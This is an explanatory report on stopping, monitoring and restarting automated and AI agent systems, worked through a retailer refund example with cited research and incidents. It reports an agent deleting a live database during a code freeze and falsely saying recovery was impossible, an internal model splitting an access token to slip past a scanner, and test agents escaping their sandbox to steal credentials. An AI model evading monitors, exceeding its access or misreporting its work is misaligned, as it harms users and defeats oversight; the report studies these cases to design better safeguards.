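When an action can't be taken back, the system can delay it. With a *cancellation window*, an approved payment waits for a fixed time and then goes out unless somebody cancels it. Unlike an approval gate, the window doesn't need anyone to respond.

In the invented incident, bad refunds cost $1,600 between 9:00 and the stop at 9:32. With a 15-minute window, every payment approved after 9:17 would still have been waiting at 9:32, and cancelling the bad ones would have cut the loss to $850. If the 9:20 alarm had also frozen the waiting payments, only payments approved in the first five minutes would have gone out, and the loss would have been $250. Freezing payments on an unconfirmed alarm is a mild interruption, since staff can release them if the alarm proves false.

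The stop has to freeze the waiting payments as well as the system that approved them. If the retailer has already scheduled the payments with its bank, they will go out even if the refund system is switched off.

Whether the window is worth having depends on how much the delay matters. A braking command can't wait at all, but refunds to a bank card often take days, so most customers wouldn't notice another 15 minutes. If every refund held for that long did count as a delayed claim at $2, the window would cost $1,200 an hour, as much as a permanent full stop.

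### Tests of undo for AI agents

In *GoEX*, an early proposal to build undo into agent software, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code that will perform it. Their software therefore lets the agent act first and lets the user reverse the result.

For databases, GoEX offers two kinds of undo. The software can have the language model write a reverse operation and test it on a small mock database. This lets other users keep working, but the model may get the reversal wrong. Alternatively, the database can leave the change uncommitted until the user accepts or cancels it, which guarantees the undo but slows the database. When no undo exists, GoEX limits the possible damage by restricting which accounts the agent can reach.

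*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much undo helps when agents repair faulty cloud systems. The software saves the system's state before each repair attempt, and the agent then runs at most 20 commands. The software scores the severity of the remaining problem from alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. If the score is no worse than before, the changes stay. Otherwise an undo program reverses them, starting with the latest, and the agent tries another plan. The software refuses commands it can't undo or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

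On 13 repair problems, agents using GPT-4o solved nine when they could undo failed attempts and retry, three when they could retry without undoing, and two when allowed a single attempt. So retrying helped little unless the agent could start again from a clean state. Thirteen problems is a small sample, and a newer model might need fewer attempts. Undo and retries also took longer, averaging about 812 seconds per problem compared with 73 for a single attempt.

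STRATUS guarantees only that the system is no worse off after each attempt. In one of the paper's examples, a bad repair raises the severity score from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Users would experience the worse state in between. The guarantee also assumes a perfect undo, which Chen and colleagues admit is hard to achieve when a system interacts with external systems.

Atomix deals with those outside effects by sorting actions before they run. Reversible actions run immediately, with a compensating action prepared, while emails and transfers are held until the rest of the task is ready to become final. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on 30 retail customer-service tasks, giving every tool call a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 17 tasks without leftover or duplicated effects, while most alternatives, including compensation alone, completed two or fewer. The advantage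 was greatest when a fault struck after an action had taken effect but before the reply arrived, the same gap that leads to double refunds.

Replaying work from checkpoints did almost as well, with 16 clean tasks out of 30, so this test gives little reason to prefer Atomix to good checkpoints. A separate test gives stronger evidence for Atomix, which blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. This protection depends on developers labelling each action correctly. If someone marks an email tool as reversible, its messages go out immediately.

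Zhu and colleagues studied what to do when the damage is uncertain. Two language models tried to finish interrupted tasks while a safety check blocked risky moves. In 58 paired runs, the models reached a verifiably safe completion 30 times when a planning program recommended the next step, and nine times when they had only the evidence. But in a separate test without language models, three simpler strategies matched the planner, each completing 28 of 37 cases. Conventional software with fixed rules may therefore be enough for recovery, and there is little reason to leave it to the agent's judgement. The planner had a list of every possible outcome, though, which operators of real systems seldom have.

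Few designs for long-running agents offer any way to roll back. *Always-On Agents* found one in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### The database that the agent said was lost

In July 2025, during a freeze on code changes, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, he was told that a rollback was impossible and that all versions of the database were gone. He later found that the rollback worked. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that checkpoints had reversed the deletion and that the agent had hallucinated its answer about restoring the data.

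If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he would have lost recoverable data. After an interruption, an agent's account of what it has done is weak evidence, whether it reports that the data is gone or that everything is back to normal. An operator should test the restoration directly, preferably on a separate copy so that a failed attempt does no further damage.

Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback systems and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is the most valuable of these changes because it keeps development mistakes away from live data. According to a description quoted by The Stack, a Replit rollback reverses edits, database changes and the conversation with the agent together, so it can also remove good work done since the checkpoint.

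### Deciding that the system is ready

*Exit criteria* are the conditions a system must meet before it returns to service. STRATUS checks whether the original alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed and whether the components are healthy. Chen and colleagues combine the three checks because each gives only a partial view.

A refund system that still wrongly approves 10% of claims could pass all these checks, because they test whether the system runs, not whether its decisions are right. The retailer should also replay past claims whose correct answers it knows. If the fault affects one claim in ten at random, replaying 50 claims has about a 99.5% chance of revealing it.

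Unfinished work needs a separate check before a restart. Gulf News recommends looking for incomplete transactions and scheduled jobs, and agreeing in advance who may approve the restart. In the refund system, every payment marked incomplete should have a known outcome or a valid idempotency key.

### Working off the backlog

A one-hour stop leaves 600 claims waiting. If the refund system has 20% spare capacity, it can decide 720 claims an hour while 600 new ones arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 120 an hour and clears in 600 / 120 = 5 hours. In general, the time needed to clear a backlog is the length of the stop divided by the spare capacity as a share of normal load, so with 10% spare capacity it would take ten hours.

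The order in which the system processes claims after the stop determines how many are late and for how long. If it takes the oldest first, nobody waits much more than an hour, but the 3,000 claims that arrive during the five hours of catching up are delayed as well. At $2 for each delayed claim, however short the delay, the stop then costs $7,200. If new claims go first, only the original 600 are late and the stop costs $1,200, but some of those 600 wait about five hours. The retailer should choose according to whether many short delays or a few long ones do more harm.

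A fallback keeps the backlog smaller from the start. After an hour on the retailer's fixed rules, only 180 claims are waiting, and the main system clears them in an hour and a half.

### Restarting without a second outage

Restarting a system can overload the systems it depends on. This happened to Google Cloud on 12 June 2025, according to the company's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). In every region, a policy change with blank fields crashed the program that checks requests to Google's cloud services. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished rolling out an off switch for the faulty part within 40.

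Smaller regions then began to recover. In some larger ones, including us-central1, restarting tasks overloaded the database they relied on, and full recovery took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Engineers had to limit how fast new tasks started and send some traffic to other databases. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that knock-on effects lasted from just before 11 a.m. until after 6 p.m. Pacific time.

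The program lacked *randomised exponential backoff*, in which each task that fails to connect waits a random time before retrying. The typical wait grows after every failure, often by doubling. This spreads out the requests so that the tasks don't all retry at once.

Google's engineers restarted more cautiously after a power failure at a London data centre on 20 October 2026. Redirected work had already overloaded neighbouring data centres in the region. Google Cloud (2026) reports that power returned to the data halls at 8:20 a.m., but engineers held back services that would have made it harder to recover the storage devices. After checking the storage, they began gradually readmitting traffic at 11:45. They accepted almost three and a half more hours of outage to reduce the risk of losing data.

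A gradual return also limits the damage if the original fault is still there. Suppose the retailer runs the refund system at a quarter of its capacity for the first half hour. The system decides 90 claims while 300 arrive, which delays another 210 and costs $420. If the fault remains, it approves nine bad refunds worth $450. At full capacity, with the backlog keeping it busier than usual, it would approve 36, worth $1,800. The slow start saves $1,350 if the fault remains, so it is worth its cost only if the chance of that is above 420 / 1,350, or about 31%. After 50 correct test claims the chance should be far lower, so the better reason to start slowly would be to avoid overloading the retailer's bank.

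## Automatic alarms and the cost of false ones

In the refund example, the alarm went off at 9:20 and the supervisor decided to stop the system at 9:30. A program that automatically stopped the system when the alarm went off would have acted ten minutes sooner and prevented $500 in bad refunds. It would also have stopped the system at every false alarm, and when faults are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is very accurate.

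### How a monitor triggers an interruption

The simplest monitors give each action a risk score and interrupt the system when a score passes a fixed threshold. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to assess changes to AI agents, gives a made-up example of a four-step run with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.94, the run ends at the third step. This prevents any harm from the fourth step, but harm from the second step has already happened.

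The monitor can check each action before the agent carries it out, which delays every action, or check it while the agent keeps working. OpenAI uses the second method for developers who build agents on its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. An alert that reports a paused request means only that OpenAI has registered a block, so developers still have to check whether their agent has stopped.

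Some actions are harmful only in combination. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and had its program reassemble them while running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token.

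OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of single actions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, though the company gives no figures. It rated all the misses as low-severity. However, one was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on a machine, and a retailer should not count such a miss as minor, because it did no damage only because the command timed out.

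A monitor of this kind could count the refunds sent to each bank account. Forty refunds of $50 to one account in an hour may each look reasonable, but a limit of three per account per day would catch them at the fourth. The first three would still go out, because the pattern appears only after several refunds.

### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* in software cuts off a component that keeps failing and later tests whether it has recovered. It has three states:

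- Closed: requests go to the component as usual, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: after too many failures, the breaker rejects requests or sends them to a fallback without trying the component.
- Half-open: after a set wait, the breaker lets a few requests through as a test. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens again and repeats the wait.

These names are easy to confuse with "fail-open", which means the opposite. An open breaker blocks requests, just as an open switch blocks electric current.

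Circuit breakers work well when failures are obvious, such as when a service doesn't answer. But a refund system that approves a bad claim still answers promptly, so a breaker that counts only missing answers would not trip. The retailer has to set the breaker to count signs of bad decisions, such as errors on test claims whose correct answers are known.

Like the replay before a restart, the half-open test needs enough claims to detect a fault reliably. With only five, the faulty refund system would pass 59% of the time. The breaker could then keep switching between the main system and the fallback, and customers would get bad refunds each time it switched back to the main system.

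### How likely an alarm is to be real

Suppose the refund system is faulty in one hour of every 1,000. The monitor raises an alarm in 95% of faulty hours and 0.5% of healthy ones. Over 100,000 hours, the 100 faulty hours produce 95 alarms and the 99,900 healthy hours produce about 500. Only 95 of the roughly 595 alarms, or 16%, are real.

In general, if f is the share of hours with a fault, d the share of faults that the monitor detects, and a the share of healthy hours with a false alarm, then

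probability that an alarm is real = d × f / (d × f + a × (1 − f)).

The chance of a fault given an alarm is much lower here than the chance of an alarm given a fault, because healthy hours outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1, so even a tiny error rate in healthy hours produces most of the alarms. People often confuse the two probabilities and expect a figure near 95%.

A 16% chance of a real fault justifies the fallback, which requires at least 12%, but not a full stop, which requires at least 40%. The next table shows the average cost over 1,000 hours if a program responds to every alarm, and each response and each fault lasts one hour.

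| Response to every alarm | Cost of interruptions | Loss from faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Fallback to fixed rules | $2,140 | $150 | $2,290 |
| Full stop | $7,130 | $150 | $7,280 |

An automatic full stop would cost the retailer more than twice as much as having no monitor. The fallback saves $710, but only if the fixed rules block every bad claim. If they prevent half of the loss, a single alarm falls short of the fallback's 24% threshold too.

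An alarm is more likely to be real when faults are more common. If the system is faulty in one hour of every 100 just after a software update, an alarm at that time has a 66% chance of being real, which would justify a full stop. A retailer could therefore let the monitor stop the system automatically during the first day after an update, and let it trigger only the fallback after that.

Moving the threshold also changes how reliable an alarm is. The figures below are invented, except for those in the middle row, which repeat the figures for the monitor above.

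| Threshold | Faulty hours with an alarm | Healthy hours with an alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 2% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5% | 16% |
| High | 70% | 0.05% | 58% |

At the low threshold, the monitor misses almost no faults, but its alarms don't justify either the fallback or a full stop. An alarm at the high threshold justifies a full stop, but the monitor misses three faults in ten. The retailer can use two thresholds, the middle one to trigger the fallback and the high one to trigger the stop.

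The operator also has to know whether a false-alarm rate is per hour or per claim. A rate of 0.5% per hour means about one false alarm every eight days. If the monitor instead scores each claim separately and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 600 it checks each hour, it raises three false alarms an hour.

Zhao and colleagues' results show that a low share of useful stops is realistic. One of their tests used an automatic gate that ends an agent's run when a command's score passes the threshold. On 1,000 recorded runs, the gate would have stopped 372 before the agent had broken any rule. The published counts imply that the agent later broke a rule in about 55 of those runs, so roughly six in seven of these stops would not have prevented a violation.

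### A second alarm

If a second, independent monitor of the same quality also raises an alarm, the chance of a real fault rises from 16% to about 97%. Real faults set off both monitors about 90% of the time, while in a healthy hour the chance that both raise false alarms is 0.5% of 0.5%, or one in 40,000. The retailer can switch to the fallback at the first alarm and stop the system at the second. This makes sense if the fixed rules still let through some of the bad claims.

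Here "independent" means that a false alarm from one monitor doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Monitors often aren't independent in this sense. After a holiday sale, customers return far more goods than usual, and two monitors that both look for unusual claims may both react. If the second monitor also goes off for half of the first one's false alarms, two alarms mean only a 27% chance of a real fault, which is too low for a full stop. The chance falls below 40% once the second monitor repeats more than about a quarter of the first one's false alarms.

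Two monitors can also miss the same fault. Zhao and colleagues had two copies of an agent work one after the other in the same workspace. Both broke the rules in 8.5% of runs, compared with the roughly 2% expected if their failures were independent. The study tested agents rather than monitors, but two copies of one model could easily make the same mistakes when checking the same claims. A second monitor is more useful if it uses different evidence. For example, one could read the refund system's reasoning while the other compares the day's total payments with the value of returned goods.

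### Pausing by default

Often a person investigates an alarm and still doesn't know whether it is real. The operator then needs a default, either to keep the system running unless someone shows that the alarm is real or to pause it unless someone shows that the alarm is false.

After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule of pausing by default. During internal tests of hacking ability, agents running on its models broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's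 servers.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, another alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents stole credentials, read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account on an internal service.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets out the new rule. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) specifies that the 30 minutes run from the page. OpenAI also aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something concerning,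 so an hour can pass between detection and the pause even if both targets are met.

If the rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, the deadline would have been 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But that alert concerned unusual use of internal credentials, and OpenAI connected it to the hacking tests only later. Staff can't pause an activity until they know which one set off the alarm. The company says it is building tools to find and halt tests by type of task or agent, which would help once staff have linked an alert to a test.

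OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have caught the agents and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, for its investigation, the company used hindsight to improve its monitor's detection of these behaviours. If the deployed system includes those improvements, the claim shows only how well it detects a known incident, and detecting a new kind of fault would be harder.

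### What an unresolved alarm means

In the refund case, pausing by default can be right even when an alarm alone doesn't justify a stop, because investigating changes the odds that the alarm is real. Suppose that within 30 minutes staff can identify 80% of false alarms as false and never dismiss a real one. Of the 595 alarms in 100,000 hours, 195 remain unresolved, and 95 of those are real. An unresolved alarm therefore has a 49% chance of being real, up from 16% at the start, which is high enough to justify a full stop.

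This depends on how good the investigators are. If they rule out less than about 71% of false alarms, the chance that a remaining alarm is real stays below 40%, and a full stop still does more harm than it prevents. The argument is also weaker if investigators dismiss real alarms, which they may start to do as they tire of seeing mostly false ones.

During the 30 minutes, the fallback is again the cheapest choice for the retailer. It costs $180, compared with $600 for a full stop and an average of $240 for carrying on when the chance of a real fault is 16%. If the alarm is still unresolved afterwards and the fallback isn't preventing enough of the loss, the retailer should stop the system.

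OpenAI's rule suits its setting because a false alarm in a training run or an internal test mostly wastes researchers' time. Pausing by default is much harder to defend where the pause itself is dangerous, as it would be for a car in a motorway lane. In such cases, the system should by default switch to a simpler controller whose safety is already established.

### Letting the alarm act alone

In its August account of the incident, OpenAI says it plans to introduce graded responses to misaligned behaviour, with the goal of fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. The technical report mentions an intermediate step, infrastructure that would terminate a test if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time. Neither was finished by early September. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of the US House of Representatives on 2 September that its engineers were still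 building automated shutdown and that, for now, people decided when to shut systems down.

An automatic shutdown happens before anyone investigates, so the alarm alone has to justify it. If the chance of a real fault is 16%, stopping the refund system for an hour, which costs $1,200, is worthwhile only if the fault would cost more than about $7,500 an hour. This supports OpenAI's plan to limit autonomous shutdown to severe issues, provided that "severe" describes the possible damage and not merely a high score.

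How easily users can recover from an interruption depends on how they access the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written before the Astra model's release, warns that the monitoring may stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. A task run through the developer interface stops, and OpenAI's documentation says there is no general way to resume the conversation. A false alarm may therefore delay a ChatGPT user by a minute, while a developer's agent may lose several hours of work.

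The documentation also tells developers not to retry a blocked task automatically. Software that retries after every error would otherwise treat the interruption as a temporary fault and start the same work again.

If the monitor itself stops working, the operator has to choose between letting actions continue unchecked (failing open) and blocking them (failing closed). OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to fail closed when review is unavailable. For the refund system, an hour without a monitor carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a $3,000 loss, or $3 on average, while blocking all refunds for an hour costs $1,200. The retailer should therefore let refunds continue through a short monitor failure unless it has reason to suspect that the failure is connected to the refunds. Failing closed makes more sense for cybersecurity agents because the possible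 damage is much larger, and because an agent or attacker able to disable a fail-open monitor could then act unchecked.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output, though this varies widely between tasks. To limit the computing required, small classifiers first examine the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text that a model produces, and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators that use more computing power. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company won't pass the cost on to customers and has not said what share of its total computing it monitors, so the figure doesn't mean that monitoring takes a fifth of everything OpenAI runs.

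Such a cost is worth paying only if the alarms prevent greater losses. In the refund case, the monitor and the fallback together save $710 per 1,000 hours, or 71 cents an hour. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of running the model, it pays for itself only if the model costs less than about $3.55 an hour, or 0.6 cents a claim. This assumes that every fault ends by itself after an hour. The monitor would be worth far more if a fault would otherwise continue until customers complained the next day.

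### Testing a gate before using it

Zhao and colleagues show how an operator can mispredict the effect of a new threshold by counting the actions it would have blocked in past runs.

The researchers gave an agent computer tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could type commands. A second model scored each command for risk, and a fixed program checked whether the agent had broken any of the sandbox's rules. They first recorded 7,200 runs in which every command went through, then tested two automatic gates live. Each gate refused commands that scored above a threshold and let the agent try again up to twice.

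| | No gate | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one refusal | None | 14% | 41% |
| Runs with a violation | about 34% | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Violations predicted by counting each refusal as a stop | | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Violations predicted by rerunning the blocked cases | | 27.9% | 15.8% |

Counting each refusal as a stop gave figures that were too low because it assumed that the agent would do nothing afterwards. Instead, the agent tried something else, which sometimes broke the rules too. The original records contained no refusals, so nobody could use them to check how the agent would respond to one.

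The error would have led to choosing the wrong gate. Zhao and colleagues had decided to approve a gate only if it kept violations to at most 25% of runs and let the agent complete at least 37% of its tasks. Under the simple count, the lenient gate meets these criteria, but it failed in the live test. The strict gate passed the live test but misses the criteria under the simple count, because every task with a refusal is counted as unfinished even though the agent often completed the task on another attempt.

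To get better predictions, the researchers saved a copy of the sandbox before each risky step. They later restored the copies, refused the command and let the agent continue from there. This took half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. The predictions were close, but the live violation rate was higher in all four such comparisons, by up to 0.8 percentage points. An operator whose prediction falls just under the limit should therefore run a live test as well.

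Better logs let researchers certify a lower limit on the violation rate. For a gate that ends the run, the log has to show whether each violation came before or after the stopping point. In one set of 300 runs, researchers with this information could certify a violation rate of at most 6.4%. Without it, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%, because any violation in a stopped run might have come before the stop.

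Telling the agent about the gate also changed the results. On the same 400 tasks, a gate that ended the run did so 181 times when the agent's instructions mentioned it, about seven percentage points more often than when they didn't. The model reads the notice along with its other instructions, so the notice can affect every command it writes, including those before the gate first acts. The notice caused the difference, but the comparison alone doesn't show how. If operators tell their agent about a new gate, records from before the notice will probably mispredict how often the gate interrupts it.

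Changing the model can make old records useless for testing an alarm threshold. When Zhao and colleagues gave a newer model the recorded inputs, it reproduced none of 99 runs. The retailer therefore needs to test its threshold again when it installs a different model.

The study used agents from a single family of open-weight models, and none was trying to evade oversight. An agent that was trying might learn from each refusal how to get a lower score on its next attempt, so a gate that allows retries could do worse against it. The tests took place in a sandbox and a simulated airline booking service, where interruptions hurt nobody. For gates that end the run, the researchers also assumed that stopping causes no later harm, which needs checking first in a service that people depend on. They calculate that one gate, with a predicted violation rate of 3.9%, would exceed a 10% limit on harm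 if 16% of its stops led to harm.

### Provoked false alarms

The calculations so far cover only accidental false alarms, but an attacker can also cause them on purpose. If a monitor interrupts the service whenever it detects suspicious activity, anyone who can produce such activity can carry out a *denial-of-service attack*, which makes a service unavailable to its legitimate users.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated such attacks on the filters that block unsafe requests to language models. Attackers can add text that makes a filter judge harmless requests unsafe, or tamper with the filter's training data. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the text can be in a template that the user's software adds to every request, so users submit it unknowingly and the filter rejects most of their requests. They may assume that the service is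 broken or that their own requests are at fault. Someone who thinks to inspect the software's configuration files can find the added text.

Developers usually test a filter by trying to get harmful requests past it. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* argues that they also need to test how easily it blocks harmless ones. Making a filter stricter after each successful attack could make it easier for attackers to get harmless requests blocked.

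Provoked alarms also make every alarm less informative. Suppose somebody sets off the retailer's monitor once a day with strange claims. In 1,000 hours that adds about 42 false alarms to the usual five, and the chance that an alarm is real drops from 16% to 2%. At 2%, even the fallback is no longer worthwhile. The retailer might raise the threshold, but the monitor would then be more likely to miss a real fault. A second monitor doesn't help if the same claims set off both.

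An attacker may also trigger an alarm to force the system onto its fallback rules. Fixed rules are easier to learn than an AI system's judgements, so a fraudster who knows them could then submit claims that the rules will approve.

The best protection is to limit how much one alarm can interrupt. If a suspicious claim blocks only the account that sent it, an attacker who sets off the alarm mostly interrupts his own claims. The retailer can require alarms from several unrelated accounts before it interrupts the whole system, though an attacker with enough fake accounts could still meet that condition. Evidence that customers can't easily manipulate, such as wrong answers on the retailer's own test claims, is a safer trigger for a full stop.

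## Human approval before an action: delay and queues

A monitor that flags a claim can hold it at an approval gate and send it to a person instead of blocking it. This is called an *escalation*. A false alarm then delays one customer briefly, as long as enough people are available to respond.

### What the person approves

Most gates require approval for one action at a time, such as a single $50 refund, which can mean many requests. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, note that one task for a coding agent, such as reorganising a program's login code, can trigger dozens.

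A person can instead approve a whole plan. If the retailer recalls a faulty kettle, a supervisor might read a list of 40 refunds and approve them together. But agents often change their plans as they work, so the approval should cover only the listed actions, and any other action should need a new request.

With a *veto window*, like the cancellation window for payments, an action goes ahead unless a reviewer blocks it in time. A shortage of reviewers therefore adds no delay, but some actions go ahead without anyone reading them.

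Reviewing an action after it happens is not an approval gate. For example, checking a hundred of yesterday's refunds may reveal a fault, but it can't stop those payments.

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 (71%) included human approval during a run. Sixteen let users set limits in advance, such as which folders the agent may open, and 14 let them write rules for the agent. None relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe.

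Wang and colleagues take this agreement between companies as evidence that human approval is more reliable than automated judgement. The evidence is weak, since companies may also add approval requests because they are easy to build or shift responsibility to the user. The count covers only whether a product has a gate, not how long agents wait or how often people refuse.

### Pausing a run and resuming it

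An agent may wait hours for an answer, and its software shouldn't have to keep running in the meantime. The toolkit from Strands Agents handles a request for approval like this:

1. Before a chosen tool runs, a function written by the developer raises an interrupt. It gives a reason, such as the list of files that the agent is about to delete.
2. The agent stops and returns control to the surrounding program.
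3. The toolkit saves the agent's state, so the program can shut down.
4. When the person answers, the program starts the agent again and passes it the answer, labelled with the interrupt's identifier.
5. The function runs a second time and now receives the answer. It either lets the tool run or cancels it.

Because the function runs again after the approver answers, anything it does before asking for approval happens twice. If a refund tool reserved $50 and then asked, it would reserve another $50 after the answer, so it should ask before reserving the money.

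In one of the toolkit's examples, the person can answer "trust" as well as yes or no. The software stores this answer and skips the question next time, without checking whether the files are the same. Someone who trusted the agent to delete three temporary files has therefore approved any later deletion in the same stored session. Wang and colleagues warn that such "always allow" answers keep widening an agent's permissions and that nothing narrows them. A safer gate would store the claim number, amount and bank account with each approval, and ask again if any of them changed.

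### When nobody answers

The toolkit's sample program waits indefinitely for the person to respond, so developers have to decide when a request expires and whether the gate then lets the action through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed).

Paying a bad refund claim costs $50 and delaying a claim costs $2, so under the cost-loss rule, paying without a review is cheaper only if the chance that the claim is bad is below 2 / 50, or 4%. Claims reach the gate because they looked suspicious, so most should stay on hold. Paying after a timeout would also help fraudsters, who could flood the gate with odd claims and wait out the time limit.

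A driverless car waiting at a junction for human approval should move to a safe state after a timeout, because driving on unchecked may cause a crash and staying in the lane blocks traffic. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven self-driving vehicle companies, reports that several of the companies often design vehicles to pull over if the vehicles can't communicate with remote staff in time. It adds that this works only if the vehicle can pull over without the staff's help.

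A reviewer's answer can also arrive too late to be valid. If the system proposes a refund at 9:00 and a reviewer approves it at noon, a shop assistant may already have paid the customer in cash. When the system resumes, it should check again that the claim is open before it pays.

### Deny, allow or ask

A gate that asks about everything wastes most of its reviewers' time. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a rule that sorts actions in three stages:

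- Deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally.
- Allow rules approve low-risk actions automatically.
- A person decides everything that is left.

The retailer might deny refunds to bank accounts it has linked to fraud, allow store credit under $20 and ask a person about the rest. Since the system checks the deny rules first, an overly broad allow rule can't release a forbidden payment.

Huang and Zhou classify actions by reversibility and by impact (how much damage an action does if it is wrong). Store credit under $20 is easy to allow because the retailer can cancel it and would lose little if it didn't. A $5,000 bank transfer is hard to recover and expensive to get wrong, so a person should review it. A $10 bank transfer is also hard to recover, but it is rarely worth a reviewer's time unless the system makes thousands of them.

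The gate's value depends on how well the rule picks out the claims that the system would wrongly approve. Suppose the rule escalates 60 of the 600 claims an hour, and during the fault the system wrongly approves 60 an hour. If the rule picked exactly those claims and the reviewers refused them all, the gate would prevent the entire $3,000 loss. If it picked claims at random, only about six of the bad ones would reach a reviewer, and the gate would prevent $300 of the loss.

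Delaying 60 claims costs at most $120 in either case. Leaving aside the reviewers' wages and mistakes, the gate is worth using if the chance of a real fault is above 4% with perfect sorting, or above 40% with random sorting. A full stop has the same 40% threshold, because holding a random tenth of the claims has a tenth of the cost and a tenth of the benefit of holding them all.

### How long claims wait for a reviewer

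Suppose a review takes two minutes on average, so each reviewer handles 30 claims an hour. Two reviewers can handle 60 an hour, which is exactly the number that arrive, but the queue still grows without limit over time because claims arrive irregularly. If no claims come for five minutes, two idle reviewers lose the time for five reviews, and they have no spare capacity to make it up later.

With three reviewers, the average wait at 60 escalations an hour is only 53 seconds. The next table shows how that wait changes as the gate escalates more claims to the same three reviewers.

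| Escalations an hour | Share of all claims | Reviewers' load | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 67% | 53 seconds |
| 72 | 12% | 80% | 2.2 minutes |
| 84 | 14% | 93% | 8.8 minutes |
| 88 | 15% | 98% | 29 minutes |
| 120 | 20% | 133% | Keeps rising; the backlog grows by 30 claims an hour |

The waits come from the *Erlang C* formula, named after A. K. Erlang, who studied queues in telephone exchanges. Let λ be the number of escalations an hour, μ the number that one reviewer handles an hour, and c the number of reviewers. Then

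average wait = P / (c × μ − λ),

where P is the probability that a claim has to wait at all. To find P, let a = λ / μ and let ρ = λ / (c × μ), which is the reviewers' load. Then

P = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X), with X = aᶜ / (c! × (1 − ρ)).

With three reviewers and 60 escalations an hour, a is 2 and ρ is 2/3, so X is 4 and P is 4 / (1 + 2 + 2 + 4), or 4/9. Dividing P by the spare capacity of 30 claims an hour gives an average wait of 0.0148 hours, or 53 seconds.

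The wait rises steeply near full load because the formula divides by the spare capacity. When escalations rise from 60 to 84 an hour, the chance of waiting about doubles, from 44% to 88%, and the spare capacity falls from 30 claims an hour to six. A 40% rise in escalations therefore makes the average wait about ten times as long. At the higher rate, a fourth reviewer would cut the average wait from 8.8 minutes to 43 seconds.

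Erlang C assumes that claims arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that all reviewers work equally fast, that no claim leaves the queue unreviewed, and that review times vary widely around their average. If every review took exactly two minutes, waits would be roughly half as long. Independent arrival is the assumption most likely to fail in an emergency.

### The San Francisco power cut

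On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may still ask remote staff to confirm that it should proceed. This is an approval gate because the car waits for an answer.

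Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a timeline of the day. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, and answers began to take longer. Some cars stopped at dark junctions to wait for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., and Mission Local (2025) reports that it announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m.

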